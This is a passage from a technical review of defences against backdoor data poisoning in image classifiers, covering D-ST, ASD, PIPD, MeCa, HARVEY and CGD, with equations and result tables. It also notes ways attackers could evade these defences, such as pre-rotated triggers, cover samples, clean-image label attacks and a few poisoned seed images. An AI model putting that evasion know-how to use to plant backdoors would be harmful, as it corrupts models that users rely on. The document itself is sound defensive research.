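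Two epochs were enough to separate poisoned from clean images under dirty-label attacks, but not under SIG or the label-consistent attack. When rotation disables the trigger on a patched airplane, its features move from the triggered images to the ordinary airplanes. These two groups lie close together because both have the label "airplane", so the change is small. Chen, Wu and Wang therefore fine-tune the network for a few more epochs with a second loss:

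L = (1 / K²) × Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)

K is the number of classes, cᵢ is the average feature list of all images labelled as class i, and cos is the cosine similarity. Minimising this loss makes the averages of different classes point in different directions. In a test, it also increased the distance between the clean and poisoned images of the target class from 0.25 to 4.96, and the sensitivity measure then separated them. The formula does not refer to poisoned images, so this is an empirical result that may not hold for other triggers.

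The measure works only if the network has learned the backdoor before the measurement, so D-ST shares some of ABL's dependence on learning speed. Cover samples and a poisoning rate of 0.3% prevented ABL from isolating the poisoned images. They might also keep the network from learning the backdoor strongly enough in two epochs for rotation to reveal it.

An attacker could also prepare for the measurement by rotating and shifting some of the triggered images before releasing the data, so that the network learns the trigger in many positions. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mellivora Capensis* that the method may be weak against such an attack. Their own procedure relies on a seemingly opposite finding, that poisoned images withstand adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to mislead the network) better than clean ones. Both findings can be true, since a slight change to the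 pixels leaves the trigger in place while a rotation moves it.

### Trusted, suspect and uncertain images

D-ST ranks the training images by sensitivity. It treats the least sensitive 20% as clean and the most sensitive 5% as poisoned, and leaves the other 75% undecided. On CIFAR-10, this gives 10,000 clean, 2,500 poisoned and 37,500 undecided images. The ranking can therefore be unreliable in the middle without causing poisoned images to be treated as clean.

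Chen, Wu and Wang state a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack, but they calculate it from the images the attacker can use. A dirty-label attack poisons 4,500 of the 45,000 images outside the target class, which is 9% of the training set. A clean-label attack poisons 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class, airplanes, which is 1% of the training set. With 2,500 suspects, even a perfect ranking would leave 2,000 poisoned images among the uncertain ones in a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, at least 2,000 of the suspects must be benign.

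In these tests, only about five of the 10,000 images in the trusted group were poisoned. Chen, Wu and Wang tried 36 pairs of transformations on CIFAR-10, and most produced trusted and suspect groups that were close to 100% correct against BadNets and Blend. Flipping an image twice failed because the second flip undoes the first. Erasing a random rectangle as the second step was less effective, since the rectangle may miss the trigger. Because so many pairs worked, the results do not seem to depend on knowing the trigger when choosing the transformations.

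The suspect group was less reliable with other networks. With a ResNet-50, every trusted image was still clean under BadNets, but only 9.00% of the suspects were poisoned, the same share as in a random selection. D-ST nevertheless reduced attack success to 5.89%, with 90.32% accuracy. Chen, Wu and Wang think the distance between features may be less informative when a network has many of them. A ResNet-50 has 2,048, four times as many as a ResNet-18.

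Chen, Wu and Wang also replaced the sensitivity measure with the loss used in ABL, the loss used in DBD, and spectral signatures, an older measure of unusual features. For this comparison, they used the resulting groups to remove a backdoor from a trained model. Splitting by sensitivity brought attack success below 0.5% for all four attacks tested. ABL's loss worked in most cases but left 24.72% attack success for Blend, while the other two measures failed against BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack. The comparison may be unfair to DBD, which measures loss on features learned without labels. If they measured DBD's loss in the briefly trained backdoored network, the poisoned images would have had a low loss and been ranked as clean.

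### Learning features from the trusted labels

With the groups fixed, D-ST trains a new feature extractor for 200 epochs by semi-supervised contrastive learning. The loss is

L = Σ over suspect and uncertain images of ℓ_self + Σ over trusted images of ℓ_sup

The first term, ℓ_self, is the label-free SimCLR loss that Huang and colleagues use in DBD. For a view i of a trusted image, D-ST uses the supervised contrastive loss:

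ℓ_sup(i) = −(1 / |P(i)|) × Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ) / τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

The symbols z, sim and τ mean the same as in the SimCLR loss. P(i) is the set of views that should resemble view i, and |P(i)| is the number of views in it. P(i) contains the other view of the same image and both views of every other trusted image in the batch with the same label. If a batch includes ten trusted images of frogs, P(i) contains 19 views for each frog view, compared with one in SimCLR.

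The network therefore learns from the trusted labels that different frogs belong together, whereas label-free training has to rely on their appearance. If a patched frog labelled "airplane" is outside the trusted group, it is paired only with its own second view, so its false label never pulls it towards the airplanes.

D-ST is also much faster than DBD. In Zhao and Wressnegger's measurements on CIFAR-10, D-ST took 1.76 hours, DBD took 19.25 hours and ordinary training took 0.52 hours. They ran DBD with 1,000 epochs of label-free training.

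### Training the classifier with a mixed loss

D-ST then freezes the features and trains the final layers for ten epochs by minimising

L = (average cross-entropy on trusted images) − λ × (average cross-entropy on suspect images)

with λ = 0.001. The first term teaches the classifier the trusted labels, and the second makes it unlearn the labels of the suspects. The uncertain images, three quarters of the data, play no part in this stage.

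ABL uses a formula of the same form but gives its isolated images a weight of 1. In D-ST, one suspect image counts 1/250 as much as one trusted image, after allowing for the sizes of the two groups.

Such a small weight can still matter because the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the score of its labelled class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Learning raises p on the trusted images and unlearning lowers it on the suspects, so the trusted images' gradients shrink while the suspects' grow. Once p is 0.99 for a trusted image and 0.01 for a suspect, the suspect has 99 times as much influence if λ = 1, but only about a tenth as much if λ = 0.001.

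Chen, Wu and Wang tested weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Every weight above zero lowered attack success, but accuracy tended to fall as the weight rose. They attribute the drop to the classifier unlearning the suspect images faster than it learns the trusted ones.

### What the labels add and what they let in

Chen, Wu and Wang compared D-ST with two simpler procedures that first train a feature extractor and then train a classifier on all the given labels with ordinary cross-entropy. One learns the features with SimCLR, which uses no labels, and the other uses the supervised contrastive loss with all the labels, including incorrect ones. All three methods use a ResNet-18. "Blend, stripes" and "Blend, cartoon" are dirty-label attacks with two different overlays. Each cell gives accuracy and attack success rate.

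| Data and attack | Features from no labels | Features from all labels | D-ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 83.54% / 2.60% | 91.32% / 99.91% | 92.77% / 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, all-to-all | 83.95% / 2.72% | 91.59% / 57.39% | 89.22% / 2.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 83.77% / 5.24% | 93.63% / 99.98% | 93.72% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend, stripes | 85.36% / 99.93% | 94.19% / 100.00% | 93.59% / 0.00% |
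| CIFAR-10, Blend, cartoon | 85.03% / 99.99% | 94.31% / 100.00% | 91.82% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 85.14% / 99.02% | 94.37% / 99.93% | 90.07% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 85.79% / 10.76% | 94.58% / 98.87% | 90.46% / 6.40% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 84.65% / 45.75% | 93.43% / 93.73% | 91.66% / 1.21% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 56.47% / 55.77% | 71.12% / 100.00% | 67.79% / 0.05% |

On CIFAR-10, learning the features from all the labels adds 8.8 points of accuracy but lets nearly every attack succeed fully. D-ST keeps 7.0 of those points while reducing attack success almost to the level that ordinary classification errors alone would produce. On CIFAR-100, using all the labels adds 14.7 points, of which D-ST keeps 11.3. The CIFAR-100 average covers only four dirty-label attacks, so it provides no evidence about clean-label triggers.

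The average attack success of 45.75% when features are learned without labels combines two very different results. The four attacks that use a small patch succeeded at most 11% of the time, while the three that cover the whole image succeeded at least 99% of the time. This would be expected if cropping and colour changes hide a patch but not an overlay. Hiding the labels during feature learning is not enough if the next stage uses all of them without precautions.

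Huang and colleagues had measured only 12.19% for Blend with the same combination, but their poisoning rate was 5% rather than 9%, which may explain part of the difference. Full DBD also did badly in Chen, Wu and Wang's tests on CIFAR-10, averaging 93.53% accuracy and 96.40% attack success. D-ST failed against several attacks when Zhao and Wressnegger re-ran it. A later section compares these conflicting results.

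### Changing only the feature learning

D-ST trains both the features and the classifier differently from the two simpler procedures. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Wang trained the features in three ways, then trained the classifier with the mixed loss each time. The last column shows D-ST.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No labels | All labels | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.63% / 1.52% | 92.98% / 0.00% | 92.77% / 0.03% |
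| BadNets, all-to-all | 83.02% / 1.65% | 93.73% / 0.73% | 89.22% / 2.05% |
| Trojan | 85.03% / 1.32% | 93.80% / 0.00% | 93.72% / 0.00% |
| Blend, stripes | 85.12% / 0.00% | 94.09% / 0.00% | 93.59% / 0.00% |
| Blend, cartoon | 83.49% / 0.00% | 94.18% / 0.00% | 91.82% / 0.00% |
| SIG | 83.10% / 0.00% | 94.51% / 99.77% | 90.07% / 0.00% |
| Label-consistent | 83.77% / 4.88% | 94.67% / 98.34% | 90.46% / 6.40% |

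Against the five dirty-label attacks, the mixed loss stops the backdoor even when the features are learned from all the labels, including the false ones. For BadNets, changing only the classifier's training reduces attack success from 99.91% to 0.00%. The same change has almost no effect on SIG and the label-consistent attack. Chen, Wu and Wang conclude that the mixed loss cannot counteract a backdoor that a clean-label attack has already planted in the features.

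The suspects probably account for this difference. In a dirty-label attack, a typical suspect is a patched frog labelled "airplane". Unlearning that label is consistent with what the classifier learns from the trusted images, where frog-like features mean "frog". In a clean-label attack, every triggered suspect really is an airplane, so unlearning its label conflicts with what the classifier learns from the trusted airplanes. Also, at least four fifths of the suspects do not carry the trigger, so most of the unlearning is unrelated to it. The classifier still associates the target class with features that the trigger can produce in any image.

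Training on trusted labels avoids this problem at an earlier stage. A striped airplane outside the trusted group is paired only with its own second view, so the feature extractor gets little training signal linking stripes to airplanes. A striped frog can then keep the features of a frog. The protection is not quite complete for the label-consistent attack, which has a measured success rate of 6.40%, compared with the roughly 1.1% that errors alone would produce.

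If a defender knew that all poisoned images had false labels, learning the features from every label would work better than D-ST. Across the five dirty-label attacks, this gives an average accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 92.2% for D-ST, with equally low attack success. In exchange for the lower accuracy, D-ST also protects against clean-label attacks.

The SIG results also show that mistakenly unlearning benign images does little harm at this weight. At least 2,000 of the suspects were benign, yet accuracy reached 94.51% with features learned from all the labels. D-ST's lower accuracy of 90.07% must therefore come mainly from its features. The same may hold on unpoisoned data, but Chen, Wu and Wang do not report testing this.

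### Other poisoning rates

The three groups stay the same size whatever the poisoning rate. Chen, Wu and Wang repeated four of the attacks at stated rates of 5% and 20%, again calculated from the images available to the attacker. D-ST averaged 89.59% accuracy and 2.87% attack success at the 5% rate, and 90.33% and 0.40% at the 20% rate. BadNets accounts for most of the difference in attack success, since it succeeded 9.44% of the time at 5% and 0.13% at 20%.

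Chen, Wu and Wang suggest that at 5% the suspect group inevitably includes some benign images, which harm the final model. This does not explain the result well, because under SIG the suspects included far more benign images and attack success was still 0.00%. A more likely cause is that fewer poisoned images leave a weaker backdoor in the briefly trained network, which makes the sensitivity ranking less accurate.

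*BackdoorBench* found the opposite trend at lower poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, where attack success under D-ST mostly rose with the rate. It attributes the rise to filters missing more poisoned images when there are more to find. Attack success also rose without a defence, so part of the trend reflects weaker attacks at the lowest rates.

### Removing the backdoor instead

The companion method, Distinguishment and Backdoor Removal (D-BR), uses the same sensitivity ranking but starts from a fully trained backdoored model. It alternates one epoch of unlearning the suspected images with one epoch of relearning the trusted ones, because unlearning alone steadily lowers accuracy and relearning alone hardly weakens the backdoor. Over the same attacks, D-BR averaged 92.42% accuracy and 0.31% attack success on CIFAR-10, and 73.36% and 0.07% on CIFAR-100. D-ST, which trains from scratch, was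 0.8 and 5.6 points less accurate without appreciably lower attack success, although the two methods used different implementations of the network. D-ST did better at the 20% poisoning rate, where the striped Blend attack succeeded 7.42% of the time against D-BR and 0.00% against D-ST.

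## Splitting the data in repeated rounds

DBD and D-ST split the data into groups whose sizes are fixed in advance. Several later procedures instead build the split over many rounds, using each round's groups to train the network that sorts the images in the next round.

### Two kinds of splitting error

Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned. A split's recall is the share of those 5,000 that it places in the suspect group, and its precision is the share of the suspect group that is poisoned. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD against Blend, as described earlier, its half-and-half split had a recall of 41.94%. The split missed 2,903 poisoned images, so the leftover poisoning rate was 11.61%, higher than the original 10%.

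Their own procedure, HARVEY, caught all 5,000 with a precision of 69.79%. Its suspect group must have held 5,000 / 0.6979, or about 7,160 images, so it discarded some 2,160 benign ones. For N images of which P are poisoned, with recall r and precision q,

benign images discarded = rP × (1/q − 1)

leftover poisoning rate = (1 − r)P / (N − rP/q)

Poisoned images that the split misses raise attack success, because the final classifier learns the trigger from them. The Blend attack succeeded 99.91% of the time after DBD's split and 0.58% after HARVEY's. Some triggers can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, and leaving fewer than 50 out of 5,000 requires recall above 99%.

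Discarding benign images lowers accuracy, and how much depends on which images are discarded. If the 2,160 discarded images were spread evenly over the classes, each class would keep about 95% of its benign examples. If they were all airplanes, the target class would lose almost half of its 4,500 benign examples. A split that discarded every airplane would produce a model that never predicts "airplane".

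### Growing a trusted pool

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced ASD, which starts with a few images known to be clean and gradually adds to them. Throughout, it trains on this trusted pool with labels and on the remaining images without labels, using MixMatch as DBD does.

The pool begins with ten clean images per class. For the first 60 epochs, ASD adds ten more per class every five epochs, choosing those with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy, so the pool reaches only about 1,300 images. For the next 30 epochs, it fills the pool with the half of the whole data set that has the lowest loss, regardless of class. By this stage the network has learned most benign images but not the backdoor, so poisoned images have a high loss. Unusual benign images also have a high loss, so ranking by loss cannot separate them from poisoned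 ones.

For the last 30 epochs, ASD uses what Gao and colleagues call a meta-split. It copies the network, trains the last three layers of the copy for one epoch on all the data with the given labels, and measures how far each image's loss falls. The loss on a patched frog labelled "airplane" might fall from 4 to nearly 0, because the trigger is easy to learn. The loss on an oddly posed frog might fall only from 4 to 3.5, and an ordinary frog has almost no loss to begin with. ASD treats the images whose loss falls least as clean and discards the copy. In tests without this stage, accuracy reached only about 80%.

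Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3% accuracy and 1.1% attack success, compared with 94.2% and 99.4% for undefended models. Gao and colleagues also designed a trigger to make the loss on poisoned images fall as slowly as on clean ones. It succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD. It probably failed against ASD because they had optimised it on a different network from the one under attack.

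The method needs clean images to start, although only 100 of them. When Gao and colleagues included up to three poisoned images in the 100, attack success stayed at or below 4.1%. With four, it jumped to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for the label-consistent attack, though it stayed low for BadNets and WaNet. A defender therefore cannot draw the starting images at random from the suspect data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about a third of the images labelled with the target class carry the trigger, and ten random draws from that class would include four or more of them almost half the time. A person checking the images would catch a frog labelled "airplane" but might miss a faint overlay on a real airplane.

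A second version of ASD avoids the problem by taking its 100 clean images from ImageNet. Training briefly on these images produces a network with about 52% accuracy and 9% to 10% attack success, and the usual procedure starts from that network. The final models had 92.1% to 92.9% accuracy and 2.4% to 3.5% attack success against four attacks. The defender still needs 100 trustworthy images, but they don't have to come from the training dataset.

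### Refining the split with the network's own channels

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) describes PIPD, a procedure that uses no clean images. PIPD first trains a network for 200 epochs with ABL's local gradient ascent. It then takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a poisoned sample and the 20% with the highest loss as a benign sample.

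PIPD then looks for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Each layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. For every channel, PIPD calculates

d = (highest response in the poisoned sample) − (μ + 3σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's response over the benign sample. It picks the channels with the largest d in each layer, adds up each image's responses in them, and divides the scores into a low group and a high group. The high group is the new suspect set. The low group joins the benign sample, which gives better estimates of μ and σ for the next round, and PIPD repeats this for eight rounds.

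Because the formula uses the highest response, a few real poisoned images are enough to reveal a channel. When Chen, Wu and Zhou filled 80% of the poisoned sample with benign images, PIPD still caught at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in five attacks.

Repeating the split greatly reduces the attack success rate. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the first round wrongly flagged around 30% of the benign images on average. A model trained after one round had an attack success rate of 99.81% for BadNets and 98.73% for Blend. After two rounds, the rates were 0.54% and 50.46%, and after three, both were below 1%.

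PIPD trains the final model normally on the benign group and unlearns each suspect only while the network still gives it its suspicious label. ABL's gradient ascent has no such stopping point. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly at 5% poisoning, the PIPD models averaged 94.50% accuracy and 0.43% attack success. Chen, Wu and Zhou measured the split for seven of the attacks, and it was perfect to two decimal places in six.

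PIPD gets slightly worse with more poison. At a 30% poisoning rate it caught 98.66% of the Blend images, which would leave about 200 of 15,000 undetected. A more serious limitation is that the defender must already know the data contains poison. Dividing scores into two groups always produces a high-scoring group, so on unpoisoned data PIPD would discard and unlearn benign images.

### Training a network to be backdoored

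*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (V&B) divides the work between two networks. The first, the Victim, trains on all the data for one epoch and afterwards only on images it is already sure about. It measures this by the entropy of its prediction,

e = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 2.3 when it spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes. The network soon becomes certain about triggered images, so repeated training on the low-entropy group makes it increasingly a detector of the trigger. The second network, the Beneficiary, trains on the images the Victim is unsure about and is the one the defender keeps.

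Splitting the data does not by itself protect the Beneficiary. The table below shows attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Each row adds a step.

| Steps | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 10.01% | 76.70% | 90.97% | 93.04% | 2.70% |
| + mixing of image regions | 0.42% | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% | 2.09% |
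| + semi-supervised training | 1.21% | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% | 3.29% |
| + label suppression on suspects | 1.00% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% | 1.06% |
| + label suppression on all images | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.54% | 1.13% | 1.01% |

The mixing step finds the region of an image that most affects the network and blends it with the same region of another image. In a poisoned image, that region is probably the trigger. Semi-supervised training then relabels the suspects with the Beneficiary's predictions, which can reintroduce the backdoor if the Beneficiary still has one. Label suppression counters this by subtracting the Victim's prediction from each label. If the Beneficiary relabels a patched frog image "airplane" and the Victim gives "airplane" a probability of 0.98, only 0.02 of the label remains. A benign frog image keeps most of its label because the Victim has learned little about frogs.

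With all the steps, accuracy was between 93.9% and 94.4%, within about a percentage point of the undefended models. V&B therefore works even when the split has fairly low recall, but it needs several further stages of training.

MeCa, a procedure by Pu and colleagues, goes further by making a network unlearn benign images. In each round, MeCa replaces a random patch of every image with an adversarial pattern and measures how much the network's prediction changes. Predictions for triggered images tend to change less, so MeCa treats the images with the largest changes as clean, unlearns them and trains on the rest. The number of images it unlearns grows each round, and the network ends up with a strong backdoor and low accuracy. MeCa then assumes that every image this network misclassifies is clean, and trains a new model on those images. An optional last step uses the new model to relabel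 the remaining images and trains it on them too.

Pu and colleagues' proof supports the idea only in the limit where there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, so the support at realistic poisoning rates comes from experiments. Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, MeCa averaged 84.29% accuracy and 0.33% attack success, or 86.65% and 0.03% with relabelling. Undefended models averaged 85.81% accuracy, well below the roughly 94% that a ResNet-18 reaches in most other studies, so the loss of accuracy is hard to compare across studies. On unpoisoned data, MeCa lowered accuracy from 87.86% to 86.04%.

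For most attacks, the attack success rate against MeCa was exactly 0.00%, although classification errors alone should produce about 1.7% at that accuracy. One possible explanation is that a strongly backdoored network assigns nearly everything to the target class. It would then classify the target class's own benign images correctly, and MeCa would set them aside as poisoned. The new model would see few examples of the target class and seldom predict it. HARVEY has a separate stage for this problem.

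### HARVEY step by step

Like MeCa, HARVEY trains a reference network to recognise poison, and it needs no clean images. It has four stages, and the user receives only the network from the last stage.

**Initial split.** HARVEY trains a network normally for 20 epochs, without data augmentation. It then marks as suspect the half of the images with the lowest reverse cross-entropy. This half contains many benign images, but if it also contains most of the poisoned ones, its poisoning rate is close to twice the original.

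**Learning the backdoor.** A new reference network starts from random settings and goes through 20 rounds. In each round, HARVEY:

1. trains the reference network on the current suspects for ten epochs, using ABL's local gradient ascent with a threshold of 0.01 so that it does not overfit the benign images among them;
2. unlearns the images that the previous round treated as benign, for one epoch and with a weight of only 0.01, skipping any image the network already gets wrong;
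3. computes the reverse cross-entropy of all 50,000 images and splits them at a fixed threshold;
4. takes the half of the new suspect group with the lowest loss as training data for the next round, and adds a few images where necessary so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original number.

The threshold does not depend on the attack. The loss is C × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the reference network assigns to the given label and C is the constant that replaces the infinite logarithm. The loss lies between 0 and C, and HARVEY splits the data at C/2. An image is a suspect if p is above one half. The number of suspects can vary with the data, unlike in DBD and D-ST. In a test with Blend, the split became stable after about ten rounds.

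**Recovering the target class.** By the last round, the reference network is so biased towards the backdoor that most benign airplanes remain among the suspects with the triggered images. Training only on the other images gives low accuracy, so HARVEY scores the final suspects again with the reference network from the first round. That network already recognises the trigger but is less biased towards the target class, so benign airplanes have a higher loss than triggered images. HARVEY returns the high-loss suspects to the benign group. Using the network from a later round, such as the ninth, recovers fewer airplanes and lowers accuracy.

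**Final training.** HARVEY discards the remaining suspects and trains a new network on everything else for 100 epochs, with ordinary cross-entropy and augmentation.

### The quality of HARVEY's split

The next table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of numbers follow from the recall and precision that Zhao and Wressnegger report.

| Attack | Poisoned images missed | Benign images discarded | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, HARVEY | Attack success, HARVEY |
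|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 of 5,000 | 3,980 | 93.80% | 93.34% | 0.56% |
| Trojan | 9 of 5,000 | 1,700 | 93.58% | 93.96% | 0.93% |
| Blend | 0 of 5,000 | 2,160 | 94.01% | 93.37% | 0.58% |
| Label-consistent | 2 of 2,500 | 1,620 | 94.25% | 93.52% | 0.49% |
| IAB | 0 of 5,000 | 2,390 | 93.62% | 93.11% | 0.77% |
| WaNet | 73 of 5,000 | 2,390 | 93.36% | 93.56% | 1.22% |

HARVEY misses hardly any poisoned images, which are the errors that preserve a backdoor, but it discards a moderate number of benign ones. Even the 3,980 benign images it discards under BadNets are less than 9% of the total, and accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. For five of the attacks, the attack success rate is close to the 0.7% that misclassification alone would produce. The rate is slightly higher for WaNet, which also has the most missed poisoned images.

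Recall was at least 97.3% in every combination of attack, network and data set that Zhao and Wressnegger tested, including those with German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. HARVEY also worked whichever of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was the target. The highest attack success rate on three other network designs was 2.15%, for WaNet on the older VGG11, where accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. In the label-consistent attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker altered all 500 images of the target class. HARVEY detected 99% of them, which left about five images of that class to train on. The model's accuracy was still 57.37%, compared with 57.43% undefended, because one class in 200 accounts for only 0.5% of the test images. The attack success rate of 0.00% is also less impressive because the model was trained on so few images of the target class.

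At a poisoning rate of 20%, attack success stayed at or below 1.64% for four attacks, but accuracy fell to between 89.56% and 92.13%, which is 1.2 to 4.0 points lower than at 10%. Part of the drop is unavoidable because only 40,000 images are benign at that rate. Zhao and Wressnegger report that at rates below 10%, HARVEY still stopped the attacks without harming accuracy.

Accuracy also drops only slightly when the data is unpoisoned. Besides the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, accuracy with the larger networks fell from 98.10% to 97.38% on traffic signs and from 58.35% to 57.78% on Tiny-ImageNet. The largest drop was for a small network on traffic signs, from 97.42% to 96.12%. Presumably, HARVEY learns the easiest benign images when there is no trigger to learn, and leaving them out of the final training does little harm.

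### What the loss and the unlearning contribute

Zhao and Wressnegger changed one part of HARVEY at a time, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy and attack success.

| Attack | Full HARVEY | Split by cross-entropy | Split by symmetric cross-entropy | No unlearning of benign images | Semi-supervised final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34% / 0.56% | 89.85% / 0.23% | 90.90% / 0.16% | 86.69% / 1.58% | 92.36% / 0.07% |
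| Blend | 93.37% / 0.58% | 87.82% / 3.01% | 93.01% / 0.61% | 88.12% / 2.53% | 94.12% / 0.22% |
| IAB | 93.11% / 0.77% | 88.44% / 0.58% | 92.76% / 0.68% | 80.92% / 7.16% | 92.87% / 0.16% |
| WaNet | 93.56% / 1.22% | 84.07% / 0.08% | 89.82% / 0.26% | 80.89% / 8.14% | 92.44% / 0.48% |

Unlearning matters most because, without it, the reference network also learns to recognise benign images well. They are then hard to tell from poison, and accuracy falls by 5 to 13 points. Semi-supervised final training lowers attack success a little further but takes six times as long as ordinary training.

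The comparison of losses is less informative than it looks. HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy only to rank and split images, not to train a network, and all three losses rank images in the same order, so the versions differ only in where they cut. Zhao and Wressnegger set the threshold for the two replacement losses at 5.0. With cross-entropy, this makes an image a suspect whenever its label has a probability above 0.7%, so the split discards far too many benign images. A cross-entropy threshold of log 2, or 0.69, would give exactly the same split as HARVEY's. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that its fixed range makes it possible to choose a sensible threshold without knowing anything about the poison.

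A threshold of 5.0 on symmetric cross-entropy corresponds to a probability of roughly one half, almost the same as in HARVEY. Yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower under WaNet and 2.4 points lower under BadNets. Small differences may grow over 20 rounds, or results may vary between runs.

HARVEY is sensitive to two other settings. Raising the threshold in local gradient ascent from 0.01 to 0.02 made it missort images under IAB and WaNet, and raising the weight on unlearning to 0.015 or more lowered accuracy or spoiled the split. The defaults worked on all three data sets, which is reassuring because a defender could not detect a bad split.

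### Why poison can be easier to identify than benign data

A network can learn to recognise poison more easily than benign images, because it needs to learn only one trigger and one target class rather than the many ways airplanes, frogs and ships can look. Until a network has learned that variety, it cannot distinguish an unusual frog from a mislabelled one. Even ASD, which builds its trusted pool from clean images, finally separates hard benign images from poison by testing how quickly a network learns the poison.

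Results on small networks provide some evidence for this argument. On a WideResNet-16-1, which has little capacity for learning the benign task, HARVEY's recall on CIFAR-10 was at least 99.4% for all six attacks, whereas D-ST detected only 7% of the BadNets images. A poison detector's errors are also less dangerous, because it tends to mistake benign images that are very easy to learn for poison, and discarding some of those reduces accuracy only slightly.

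The argument assumes that poison is the easiest thing in the data to learn. An attacker can try to add something easier, such as many copies of one benign picture (a later section describes a test of this). Cover samples, which defeated ABL's isolation step, make the trigger harder to learn. Repeated rounds may help here, since MeCa reduced the success rate of two attacks with cover samples to 0.00% on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks succeeded only 53% and 37% of the time without a defence.

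Clean-image attacks are even harder to defend against. The attacker changes only labels, so the training set contains no visible trigger for a reference network to learn. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports re-runs of ASD and PIPD against two such attacks, FLIP and GCB, on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. FLIP succeeded 62.2% of the time against ASD and 66.9% against PIPD, while GCB succeeded 100% and 87.7% of the time, respectively. Across all 11 attacks in the re-runs, average attack success was 45.7% for ASD and 20.3% for PIPD, far above the original figures. Zhao and Wressnegger did not include a clean-image attack among their six. HARVEY would probably have trouble with one, because a reference network that has not learned the altered labels gives those images a high loss, and HARVEY would keep them as benign.

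All six also have a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the reference network would have to recognise the object as well as the trigger, which would remove much of the advantage of learning the poison first.

### Splitting methods of 2025 and 2026

The CLIP-guided method, CGD, uses both a benign reference and a poisoned one. The benign reference is CLIP, which can classify images without training on the suspect data. The poisoned reference is the defender's own network after five epochs on that data. CGD flags an image if CLIP gives its label a very low probability, which exposes false labels, or if the defender's network has an unusually low loss on it, which exposes clean-label poison. It treats an image as clean only if it passes both tests by a sufficient margin, and leaves the remaining images out of both groups. It then fine-tunes the backdoored network to relearn the clean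 images, unlearn the flagged ones and bring its predictions for the flagged ones closer to CLIP's.

Across the 11 attacks, CGD averaged 93.2% accuracy and 0.2% attack success, and neither clean-image attack succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. A model that was never trained on the false labels can use them to detect these attacks. CGD relies on CLIP, an outside model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so it does not train from the suspect data alone. CLIP does not have to be good at the task, however. With a version that was only 7.5% accurate, attack success was still only 0.7%, and CGD's accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

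ABCS, a 2026 method from Zhao and Wressnegger's work on cumulative entropy, selects a coreset, a smaller set of images that is informative enough to train on, instead of trying to recover every benign image. Images with uncertain predictions are the most useful for training and are rarely poisoned.

ABCS begins with a warm-up that sets the size of the coreset by counting the images whose entropy exceeds the average for correctly classified ones. In each later epoch, it trains on all the data, weakens what the network has learned from the uncertain images, and adds each image's entropy, rescaled to between 0 and 1, to a running total. It then trains a new model on the images with the highest totals. To weaken the learning, ABCS trains on softened labels, for example 70% "frog" instead of 100%. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a fixed end point and does not drive predictions to extremes.

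The running total matters because the entropy at any one epoch is unreliable. In tests with Blend at 5% poisoning, selecting 40% of the data by entropy at a single epoch sometimes gave an almost clean set but more often let in many poisoned images, especially late in training. Adding up entropy over the epochs brought the poisoning rate of the selected set close to zero. A set of that size omits more than half of the benign images, yet Zhao and Wressnegger report a negligible loss of accuracy, so the number of benign images a split discards is a poor measure of how much accuracy it loses.

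Other recent work requires clean images. Guo and colleagues use a small verified set to find samples whose labels look inconsistent, remove them, and unlearn features related to the backdoor during fine-tuning. *SCR* reconstructs each image's features from clean reference images and looks for a class in which many samples deviate in the same direction. Across twelve attacks on three data sets, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the benign ones. HARVEY's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 3% to 9%. Models retrained on the data that *SCR* kept came within 0.3 points of the best attainable accuracy, although some individual classes lost more. *SCR* covers only attacks with a single target class.

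Most of these experiments use data sets with classes of equal size. *RPP* (2026) criticises the assumption of balanced classes and presents a poisoned-sample detector that has a formal certificate and is designed to work on unbalanced data as well. Imbalance is a particular problem for splits based on loss, because a network learns rare classes late and may give their images the same high loss as mislabelled ones.

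## Discounting, diverting or overriding the backdoor

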